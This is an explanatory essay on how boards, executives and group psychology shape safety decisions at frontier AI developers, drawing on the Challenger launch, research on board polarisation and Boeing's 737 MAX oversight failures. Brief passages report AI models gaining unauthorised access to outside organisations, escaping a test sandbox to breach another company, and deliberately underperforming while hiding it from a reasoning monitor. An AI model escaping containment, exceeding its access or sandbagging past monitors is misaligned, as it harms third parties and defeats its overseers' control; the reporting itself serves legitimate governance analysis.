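# How boards, leaders and group pressure shape safety decisions at frontier AI developers

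## Who makes safety decisions at an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. California and the European Union now require these companies to assess the most severe risks of their models and report serious incidents, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI complies. But the company still decides whether to release a particular model, and very few people within it make that decision: a chief executive, some senior staff, and a board of directors that may have the power to overrule them.

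Who these people are may matter a lot. An overconfident chief executive, a close-knit group that dislikes disagreement, or a board that owes its seats to the founder could release a model that more sceptical people would have held back. But companies with ordinary leaders also take risks when they stand to make money, when a rival is about to act, or when nobody has told the leaders about the danger.

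### Kinds of safety decision

A safety decision is a choice to start, continue, pause or release an AI system, to disclose an incident, or to change the company's own safety rules. The year 2026 supplied examples of each:

- Starting. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, as it explained in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
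- Pausing and continuing. The same month the company reported a two-week pause in that kind of training for its latest models, which it used to secure its research systems. Some work resumed under new controls while other work stayed on hold.
- Releasing or holding back. In September OpenAI decided not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.
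- Disclosing an incident. In July, CBS News notes, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.
- Changing the rules. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy from top to bottom. The log that Anthropic (2023) keeps of the policy runs to eight versions since September 2023.

A model can do damage before its release, although release gets most of the attention. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. Changes to a company's policy govern every later choice, but they are also easy to overlook because they don't involve a particular model.

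### From test results to the board

OpenAI has published enough about one release, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, to trace the decision most of the way up the company. The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a safety framework, which is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds in each area. Both depend on severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "High" makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at "Critical" opens a new route, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

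Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group weighs all the evidence, not a single score, to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra, reached on the night of 6 August, was that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. It made this public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The 2025 text of the framework calls for halting further development of a model at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It is debatable whether a partial pause plus new controls satisfies that rule, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

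The later evidence was also mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, describes a test in which Astra had to break into a widely used web browser without human guidance. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI classed the model as Critical, although a group that wanted to play down the risk could have cited that last finding.

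Staff then write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and what risk is left. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI writes in the card that, for Astra, this internal report informed both the group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. An outsider can learn the outcome from this, but not whether anyone in the group argued against it. One condition of the release was that OpenAI would at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

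At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. The same person appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, and OpenAI says explicitly that the advisers have no power to "filibuster". The advisers therefore owe their positions to the person they advise, though this doesn't show that their advice is bad or that Altman ignores it.

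At this step, the leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk, which was not trivial in Astra's case. On the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In one test, researchers told the model to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the older model. OpenAI responded that Astra had been instructed to do this, and that in its other tests the model was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

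The board comes last. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and, according to the foundation, "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI". Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its concerns extend well beyond threats to human existence (Fortune, 2025). Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave the committee more power. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the committee can now halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. However, the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, so the chief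 executive's decision stands if the committee does nothing.

Other developers assign these decisions differently. Anthropic's board and a body of outside trustees must approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on "marginal risk", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. It is less clear whether the board has the final say on everyday release decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's share prospectus to defer to the board.

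### What a board can do and what it knows

A board of directors hires and fires the senior managers who run a company, approves budgets and pay, and advises on long-term strategy. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes these roles for start-ups. The board can also set rules for managers and demand information from them. In a start-up backed by venture capital, the investors often hold most of the votes and so control the board, which is one reason some AI developers have looked for other arrangements.

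The strongest of these powers, though a blunt one, is to remove the chief executive. OpenAI's board used it against Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which hindered the board's ability to do its job. A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety.

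Any board can have this problem, even if its managers are honest. Directors do not run the tests, and they are not usually present when researchers debate what a result means. They rely on what management sends them, typically after several people have summarised it. Directors' right to demand a report helps only if they have some idea that a report worth requesting exists.

Companies can also open other channels for safety information. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendations, and may report suspected breaches of the framework. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief its trustees regularly, and the trustees can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Outside review seems to me the more valuable kind of channel, because it gives overseers an assessment that management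 did not write.

### Legal forms

How independent a board is depends a great deal on who appoints it, and AI developers have chosen several unusual answers.

A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a business. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns only 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all of that company's directors.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Both OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic take this form. This duty leaves directors a lot of discretion, but OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware limit it. In safety and security decisions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. Not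 For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has scrutinised OpenAI's restructuring, considers this the most important concession the two states obtained.

A trust that elects directors gives that choice to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors.

Supervoting shares concentrate power in their holders, usually the founders. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and each share carries one vote, the founder has 10% of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or about 53%, and can win any ordinary vote alone. Founders control Meta and Google through such shares.

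One company can combine several of these forms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust, and its founders also keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The other structures also depend largely on character, because the law can settle who holds a power but cannot ensure that they will use it when colleagues are impatient and a launch date is close.

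### Groupthink, overconfidence and narcissism

Three ideas from psychology and management research come up often when people explain bad decisions at the top of companies.

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the tendency of a cohesive group to seek agreement instead of examining alternatives and risks. Each member may have doubts but keep them private.

Overconfidence means overrating one's own ability or prospects, or being surer of one's estimates than their accuracy warrants. A chief executive can be overconfident even in a company where people often argue.

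Management researchers use "narcissism" to mean a personality trait marked by self-regard and a need for admiration. Everyone falls somewhere on the scale they use to measure it, and a high score is not a clinical diagnosis.

### How to judge a case

To understand a safety decision, it helps to know who made it, what they knew at the time, who objected, and what changed as a result. The public record rarely includes all of this. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and keeping it from giving up too easily, and that this model had fallen short on scope. Outsiders therefore know the outcome and some of what the company knew, but Jain's statement did not cover who made the decision or whether anyone had pressed for release.

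The gaps matter because there are at least three explanations that need no psychology at all.

The first is money. A release brings in revenue and a pause delays it, so a company can make a reckless decision even if nobody there is overconfident or afraid to speak. The evidence would be revenue targets, fundraising dates, and messages citing them as a reason to launch. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is some evidence against the crudest version of this explanation. OpenAI reported high costs and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company that cared only about the next quarter probably wouldn't have accepted that, although one that feared the consequences of a second Hugging Face incident might have.

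The influence of competition is hard to separate from that of money, since losing ground to a rival also costs money. OpenAI's framework should produce a public record of competitive pressure in one situation. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements. The company must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. When a company does not admit to competitive pressure, the evidence is more likely to be in dates, such as a launch brought forward just after a rival's announcement. Comparing companies also helps. If five developers with very different leaders all make the same choice under the same pressure, the leaders' personalities explain little about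 that choice.

Missing information can also explain a bad safety decision. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. People can approve something dangerous in good faith if nobody is monitoring the part that goes wrong. A dated warning, with proof of who received it, helps show who knew of the danger and when. If nobody gave a warning, the decision may not need a psychological explanation. But if an engineer saw the danger and kept quiet because everyone else had made up their minds, groupthink caused the information to be missing, and both explanations apply.

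A psychological explanation needs its own evidence, and ruling out the other three explanations is not enough. Evidence of groupthink could be testimony from members who had doubts but did not voice them, or minutes of a meeting that considered only one option. Evidence of overconfidence could be a series of written forecasts that were wrong in the same direction. Narcissism is the hardest of these to establish because a single decision cannot reveal a trait, and researchers who study it compare many executives. Companies seldom publish minutes or internal forecasts. "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed," the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, because companies do not have to disclose very much. Such records tend to come out after a disaster, when an official inquiry can compel people to produce them, and the fullest so far concern spacecraft and airliners.

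## The Challenger launch and the theory of groupthink

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold, but their managers overruled them. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned people on both sides of that argument. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) is so detailed that psychologists have searched it for evidence of groupthink ever since.

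### The evening of 27 January 1986

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past some of them. Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast that afternoon and raised the alarm. By 8:45 p.m. they were on a conference call with the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where the shuttle stood.

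Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, explained that an O-ring has a fraction of a second to move into place at ignition. Cold hardens the rubber, and he compared sealing a joint with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring moved too slowly, gas would get past it, and the backup ring might then fail to seal too. His best evidence came from the January 1985 flight, after which jet-black grease ran along 110 degrees of one joint's circumference.

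Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a ring in October 1985, on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that there had been much less of it. But when the others asked him to quantify the risk, he couldn't, and he said he had been trying to get the test data since October.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, still clearly recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, rejected the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by it, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. He later told the commission that people had quoted the April remark out of context,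 that he doubted anyone in Utah had heard it, and that NASA had not directed Thiokol to reconsider. Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The private talk took half an hour. According to Boisjoly, Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that rings had still sealed in tests with far more material cut out of them than the worst erosion so far had removed, and that the backup ring would hold if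 the primary one failed. Lund and Mason remembered the talk as a calm discussion of the facts.

Lund explained to the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove that the seal would fail.

At 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the call spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept urging the NASA managers beside him to delay. Soon afterwards Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the director of Kennedy all testified that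 they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also considered it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Several of them said the same, although they would have found it hard to say anything else after seven deaths. Commercial pressure and missing information therefore explain much of the decision without any appeal to psychology.

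### Janis's model applied to that evening

Irving Janis based the theory of groupthink on cases from American foreign policy. In 1972 he contrasted decisions that ended badly, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam, with two he admired, the Marshall Plan and the later stage of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1982 he added the Watergate cover-up to the failures. James Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998) reviews the finished model and the research on it.

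Janis's model starts with seven preconditions. The group is cohesive, has little contact with outsiders, and has no methodical way of reaching decisions. Its leader pushes a favoured option. Its members think alike, are under stress from an outside threat, and have low self-esteem. Janis thought these conditions lead members to seek agreement for its own sake, which produces eight symptoms. The testimony about the Challenger call matches some of the symptoms much better than others.

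| Symptom of groupthink | Evidence from the evening of 27 January |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Weak. Mulloy cited 24 successful flights, but both sides discussed how the seal might fail. |
| Collective rationalisation | Strong. Thiokol's managers assembled reasons for launching once Mason had called for a management decision. |
| Belief in the group's own morality | None to speak of. |
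| Stereotyped views of outsiders | None to speak of. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Strong. Hardy said he was appalled, and Mason asked Lund to think like a manager. |
| Self-censorship | Mixed. Two engineers objected forcefully, but nobody answered when Reinartz invited disagreement. |
| Illusion of unanimity | Strong. The director of Marshall testified that Reinartz had described a unanimous position to him. |
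| Mindguarding (shielding the group or its leaders from unwelcome information) | Disputed. Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich, but Mulloy considered the issue resolved at their own level. |

Further evidence on self-censorship comes from Robert Ebeling, the engineer who had called the first meeting that afternoon. He shared Boisjoly's fears but did not confront the managers that evening. Ten years later he said on television that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

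Janis expected the symptoms to produce seven faults in the decision process. The group considers too few alternatives and objectives, fails to examine the risks of its preferred option, and does not reconsider options it has rejected. It looks for too little information, favours information that suits it, and makes no contingency plans. Thiokol's managers did consider the obvious alternative of waiting for warmer weather, which their engineers had advised. They handled information worse, treating the lack of proof that cold was dangerous as a reason to fly, when the missing data could just as well have been a reason to wait.

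The Challenger decision fits the preconditions for groupthink badly. The people on the prelaunch call worked for either the customer or the supplier, sat in three different states, and argued for two hours. Experts gave the main presentation, so the group was not cut off from their advice. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998), Turner and Pratkanis cite the decision as a case with little evidence of cohesion in the usual sense of members liking one another.

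Esser's review describes three analyses, all based mainly on the commission's report, that nevertheless concluded the disaster was a case of groupthink. In 1991, Moorhead, Ference and Neck found all eight symptoms. In 1995, Esser found five, all but invulnerability, morality and stereotyping. In 1989, Esser and Lindoerfer had identified 88 statements in the report that were relevant to Janis's model and coded each as evidence for or against it. Statements supporting the model were twice as common as those against it, and their share rose during the last 24 hours before launch.

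The two-to-one score is decent evidence of pressure towards agreement, but it is weaker than it sounds. About a third of the statements counted against groupthink, and the commission had chosen its excerpts to explain a process it considered flawed. Careful readers of the same testimony can also find either five symptoms of groupthink or eight, which suggests that the model is imprecise.

### Normalisation of deviance

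The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival account in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* dates to the tenth anniversary of the disaster. Her account starts years before the conference call, when engineers and managers found damage to the O-rings after flights, worked out an explanation for it, and judged the risk acceptable. The next damaged ring then looked like something they already understood. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without bullying or conspiracy, and the people involved can believe throughout that they are following the rules.

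Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence fits her account. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After erosion reached a backup ring in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights. The booster project did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no report on it carried over from one flight to the next. Aldrich told the commission that in readiness reviews during 1985, another instance of erosion was merely noted and described as no cause for concern. Even Boisjoly had brought a chart of the reasons for continuing to fly, and he described part of it as his "comfort basis" under normal conditions.

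Vaughan explains better than Janis why the managers were not more alarmed. They had seen soot and erosion before, and every shuttle had returned safely. She also explains better why they did not tell Aldrich. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were for his own level to handle, that nobody had broken a launch rule, and that managers at his level settled many problems without telling Aldrich. Janis's theory suggests he was a mindguard, but he may have been doing what he did before every launch. The commission, however, was troubled by Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself.

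But normalisation cannot easily explain why Thiokol changed its mind during a half-hour private talk. The engineers had seen the same flights as the managers and were still frightened. In 1985 Boisjoly had warned his superiors in a memo that they risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities". No new measurement arrived during the talk, although Mason said it had made clearer how well the damaged rings had sealed in tests. The larger changes were that an important customer had shown its displeasure and that the decision had passed from a roomful of engineers to four managers.

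Pressure from above explains that reversal better than the idea of a cosy group that could not imagine failure. In 1989 McCauley, whose work Esser reviews, distinguished group members who come to believe the group's view from those who comply in public but keep their doubts. Janis mostly had the believers in mind, but McCauley judged that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had involved compliance, and Lund's testimony suggests the same of the Challenger decision. Both processes were probably at work before the launch. Years of harmless damage had made flying the default, so the engineers had to prove their case to an impatient customer within a few hours.

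### How the theory has fared in tests

Janis relied on case studies and apparently found experiments rather sterile, according to an article in The Psychologist. Others did run experiments, but Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of any kind in 25 years, even though groupthink is one of the best-known ideas in social science. They partly blame the model's many variables and vague definitions. It is also unclear whether groupthink requires all the preconditions or gets worse as they accumulate, and no published study supported either reading.

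Janis considered cohesion the most important factor in groupthink, but it has received the least support in laboratory experiments. Experimenters have tried to vary cohesion by using groups of friends and groups of strangers, telling members that their personalities matched, and offering prizes to the best team. Most found no effect or a mixed one. In a 1985 experiment by Leana, members of groups without cohesion censored themselves more than members of cohesive groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They found hints that cohesion did harm in large groups when it came from personal liking, but not when it came from commitment to the task. Cohesion may be hard to create among strangers who meet for an hour, and Esser leaves open the possibility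 that the experimenters never produced it.

Directive leadership has held up much better. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, participants played school administrators who had to decide what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Each participant received some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could see which facts they shared. Groups whose leader encouraged open discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the facts than groups whose leader pushed a view. It made no difference whether the members were friends. Leana's groups had to rank six employees for dismissal. When the leader announced a preference early, members tended to accept it but expressed less private agreement with it. Lund's testimony suggests the same kind of compliance.

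These experiments measured discussion more successfully than they measured bad decisions. Flowers did not score the quality of her groups' decisions, and Turner and Pratkanis found few experiments in which groupthink conditions made decisions worse. One of the few was their own 1992 experiment with two colleagues, in which they warned some groups that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups made poor decisions under this threat, as Janis would have expected. Groups that were neither cohesive nor threatened also made poor decisions, which he would not have expected. Threatened groups did better if the experimenters gave them an excuse for failing.

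Tetlock and four colleagues ran the most ambitious test on real events, also in 1992. They took Janis's seven cases and added three that he had suggested might be groupthink: Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, the 1975 rescue of the crew of the ship Mayaguez, and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. For each case, they used books and articles by historians and others to describe the group with a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts a fixed set of statements by how well each one fits. They then compared each description with ideal patterns for groupthink, careful deliberation, and other kinds of good and bad decision-making.

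All seven of Janis's classifications held up. Appeasement also matched the groupthink pattern, but the Mayaguez and Iran decisions did not. The Iran result is a warning that a group can deliberate reasonably well and still preside over a disaster. When Tetlock and colleagues tested the links in the causal chain, faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted the search for agreement, which in turn predicted the symptoms of groupthink and a faulty decision process. Cohesion and a stressful situation predicted very little. Ten cases are a small basis for a causal model, though, and the study relied on writers who already knew the outcomes.

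Another study supports the last step in the theory. In 1987, Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises and found that American presidents who followed a more faulty decision process tended to get worse results. Any sensible theory of decision-making would predict this, so the finding is little evidence for groupthink in particular.

The two reviews, published in the same journal issue, drew different conclusions from this evidence. Esser thought it too early to judge the theory and valued it mainly for the ideas it had provoked. Turner and Pratkanis were more critical of its popularity, noting that textbooks presented groupthink as fact even though researchers had rarely observed the full set of effects and nobody had confirmed the whole causal sequence. They found it ironic that a warning against conformity had spread partly through conformity. Later work did not change the evidence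 much. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still judged that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

Two parts of the theory are worth keeping: a leader who states a preference early narrows the discussion, and a group without a sound procedure is more likely to agree too soon. Both fit Thiokol's private discussion, which Mason opened by calling for a management decision and which ended without a poll of the engineers. The evidence on insulation from outsiders is weaker. Insulation predicted groupthink in historical cases, but only one experiment had tested it, with mixed results. The popular idea that members of a friendly team like each other too much to argue has the least support, so friendliness is a poor reason to suspect a board of groupthink.

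### Group polarisation on corporate boards

Researchers have better evidence about boards for a related idea, group polarisation, which is the tendency of a group's view after discussion to be more extreme than its members' average view before it. The idea began with a 1961 student thesis by Stoner, whose participants made riskier choices after discussing them. Later experiments showed that discussion can also make cautious people more cautious.

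Group polarisation has two standard, compatible explanations. One is that people in the majority speak up confidently while those in the minority hold back for fear of looking foolish or disloyal. The other is that most members lean one way, so most of the arguments they raise do too, and members hear new reasons for what they already thought. Challenger is not an example of polarisation, because Thiokol's engineers began the evening against the launch and polarisation should have left the company more firmly against it.

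David Zhu (2013), in *Group polarization on corporate boards*, looked for the effect in takeovers, where the buyer usually pays a premium over the target's market price. Zhu had no record of what directors thought before a meeting, so he inferred it from the premiums they had seen on the boards where they served. He then compared the average of those premiums with the one the board later approved.

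Suppose the directors of one company have seen premiums that average 30%, and those of another have seen premiums that average 50%. If each board simply matched its members' experience, the premiums they approved would also be 20 points apart. Polarisation would widen the gap, for example to 26% and 54%. In a statistical analysis, the slope would then be greater than one, meaning that each extra point of average experience raises the approved premium by more than a point. Zhu reported strong support for this pattern.

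Zhu found the same pattern in chief executives' pay in *Group Polarization in Board Decisions About CEO Compensation* (2014), which followed Fortune 500 companies from 1995 to 2006. Outside directors who had seen high pay elsewhere approved still higher pay, and those who had seen low pay approved still lower pay. Both papers grew out of Zhu's doctoral dissertation, which also found polarisation in decisions about diversification. The dissertation used the records of Fortune 500 directors on boards across American public companies between 1991 and 2006.

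Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Group Polarization in Board Decisions about Strategic Change*, repeated the test in China, with 8,172 observations from 2,537 listed companies between 2008 and 2018. They measured how much companies changed strategy after their performance fell, using six financial ratios such as research spending as a share of sales. Again, the boards' decisions followed the direction of their members' experience but were more extreme.

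None of these researchers sat in on a board meeting, so other explanations are possible. For example, a company that already plans an expensive takeover may recruit directors who have approved expensive takeovers before. However, past experience is a crude measure of what a director thinks, and crude measures usually make a slope look flatter than it is, so the true slope is probably even further above one.

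Polarisation was weaker on American boards whose directors were demographically alike, although Janis had listed similarity among members as a danger. Perhaps people find it easier to disagree with others who resemble them. It was also weaker where the directors in the minority had more relevant expertise. American boards with more influence over management polarised more, while Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese boards with more power relative to the chief executive polarised less. The studies measured power differently, so these results may not really conflict. Still, the American result suggests that a strong, independent board may not be a moderate one. It could exaggerate its members' initial leanings, whether towards bold launches or towards caution.

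### Why five directors may be no better than one

A board's size is only an advantage if its members make different mistakes. Suppose five directors vote on whether an AI model is safe to release, and each of them, judging alone, would be right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chances of a correct majority are:

- all five right: 0.7⁵, or 16.8%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36.0%
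- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%

The total is about 84%, much higher than any single director's 70%. If all five err together, because they rely on the same report or all follow the chair, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no more often than one director. If they err together on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right about 77% of the time.

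If misleading information leaves each of five directors only 40% likely to be right, a majority of their independent votes will be correct just 32% of the time. NASA had several layers of review above Mulloy, but the O-ring problem did not appear in the readiness papers for the flight. Aldrich and Moore were both wrong for that reason, and another official reading the same papers would have been wrong too.

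Directors who talk to one another give up some of their independence, but they can also pool what they know. In a theoretical model by the economist Nadya Malenko, a wish to conform worsens decisions when directors interact only at the meeting where they decide and have little time for discussion. If they can also confer beforehand, though doing so takes effort, the same wish may improve decisions, because a director who dislikes being outvoted has a reason to persuade the others.

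## Boeing's 737 MAX and what research says about boards and safety

NASA's top officials approved the Challenger launch because a reporting system had failed them, whereas Boeing's directors had barely set one up. Two of the company's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) gives a detailed account of what the board did before the first crash and between the two crashes. The court was deciding whether a shareholders' lawsuit could go ahead, so it had to take the plaintiffs' well-supported allegations as true, and no trial later tested them. But the plaintiffs had used their right to inspect company records, and much of their case came from the board's minutes and emails.

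### What the board did before and between the crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the position of its engines tended to push the plane's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing told pilots and regulators too little about it. In both crashes, a faulty reading made the software force the plane towards the ground.

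The Delaware Court of Chancery found that no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. The risks the Audit Committee dealt with were mostly financial. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it. Managers reported when they saw fit, and mainly passed on favourable news or information about strategy. Some managers had seen warning signs before the first crash, but the board never heard about them. The directors argued that their general work on risk and the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had covered safety. The court answered that a company can satisfy its regulator without its board monitoring safety.

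The board had thirteen members at the time, including a former White House chief of staff, a former ambassador, and current or former heads of an insurer, a drug company and an electric utility. Only a few had worked in aviation or engineering, among them Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, and Lawrence Kellner, who had run Continental Airlines. Nearly all the members were independent of management, but most would have struggled to question an engineer about a flight-control system.

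The first crash, of a Lion Air flight off Indonesia, happened on 29 October 2018. According to the court, Boeing's directors did not request information about it, and management first sent them some a week later. Attendance at their first call about the crash, in late November, was optional. Muilenburg assured them that the plane was safe, and they accepted this. In February 2019 they considered an internal investigation but postponed it until the regulators had finished theirs. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March. The court concluded that the board had treated the first crash as a public relations problem and a legal risk when it should have been asking whether the aircraft was safe.

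Money and competition largely explain why Boeing built the plane it did. It launched the MAX in 2011 because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient plane, and airlines wanted a model their pilots could fly without expensive retraining. Missing information explains much of the board's inaction before October 2018, but it is a poor explanation for the board's conduct after that, when a nearly new airliner had crashed, the FAA had issued an emergency order and newspapers were reporting that pilots had not known about the software.

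The directors seem to have relied on one man's account of a problem he was responsible for, and they had no other source to check it against. I see little sign of groupthink in Janis's sense, since the court did not describe directors who had doubts and kept quiet about them.

### The duty of oversight

The lawsuit was a derivative action, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Shareholders must normally ask the board to sue first. To skip that step, they must show with specific facts that at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Plaintiffs therefore have to make much of their case before they can question witnesses.

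The claim that Boeing's directors breached their duty of oversight is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision. Directors breach this duty if they entirely fail to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore the problems reported through it. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), a memo by the law firm Goodwin, stresses that the failure of a reporting system does not prove bad faith.

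Most claims fail because almost every large company has some kind of reporting system, and directors rarely leave written evidence that they deliberately ignored a danger. Delaware's judges have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes. The standard is strict because if directors had to pay personally whenever a known risk turned into a loss, few sensible people would join a board, and those who did might refuse every risk.

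*Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in June 2019, showed that a plaintiff could meet this standard. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and people had died. The company made little except ice cream, so the court called food safety "mission critical". The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers followed some food regulations and briefed the directors on operations in general, but the court held that this did not amount to an effort by the board to monitor food safety, and let the claim proceed.

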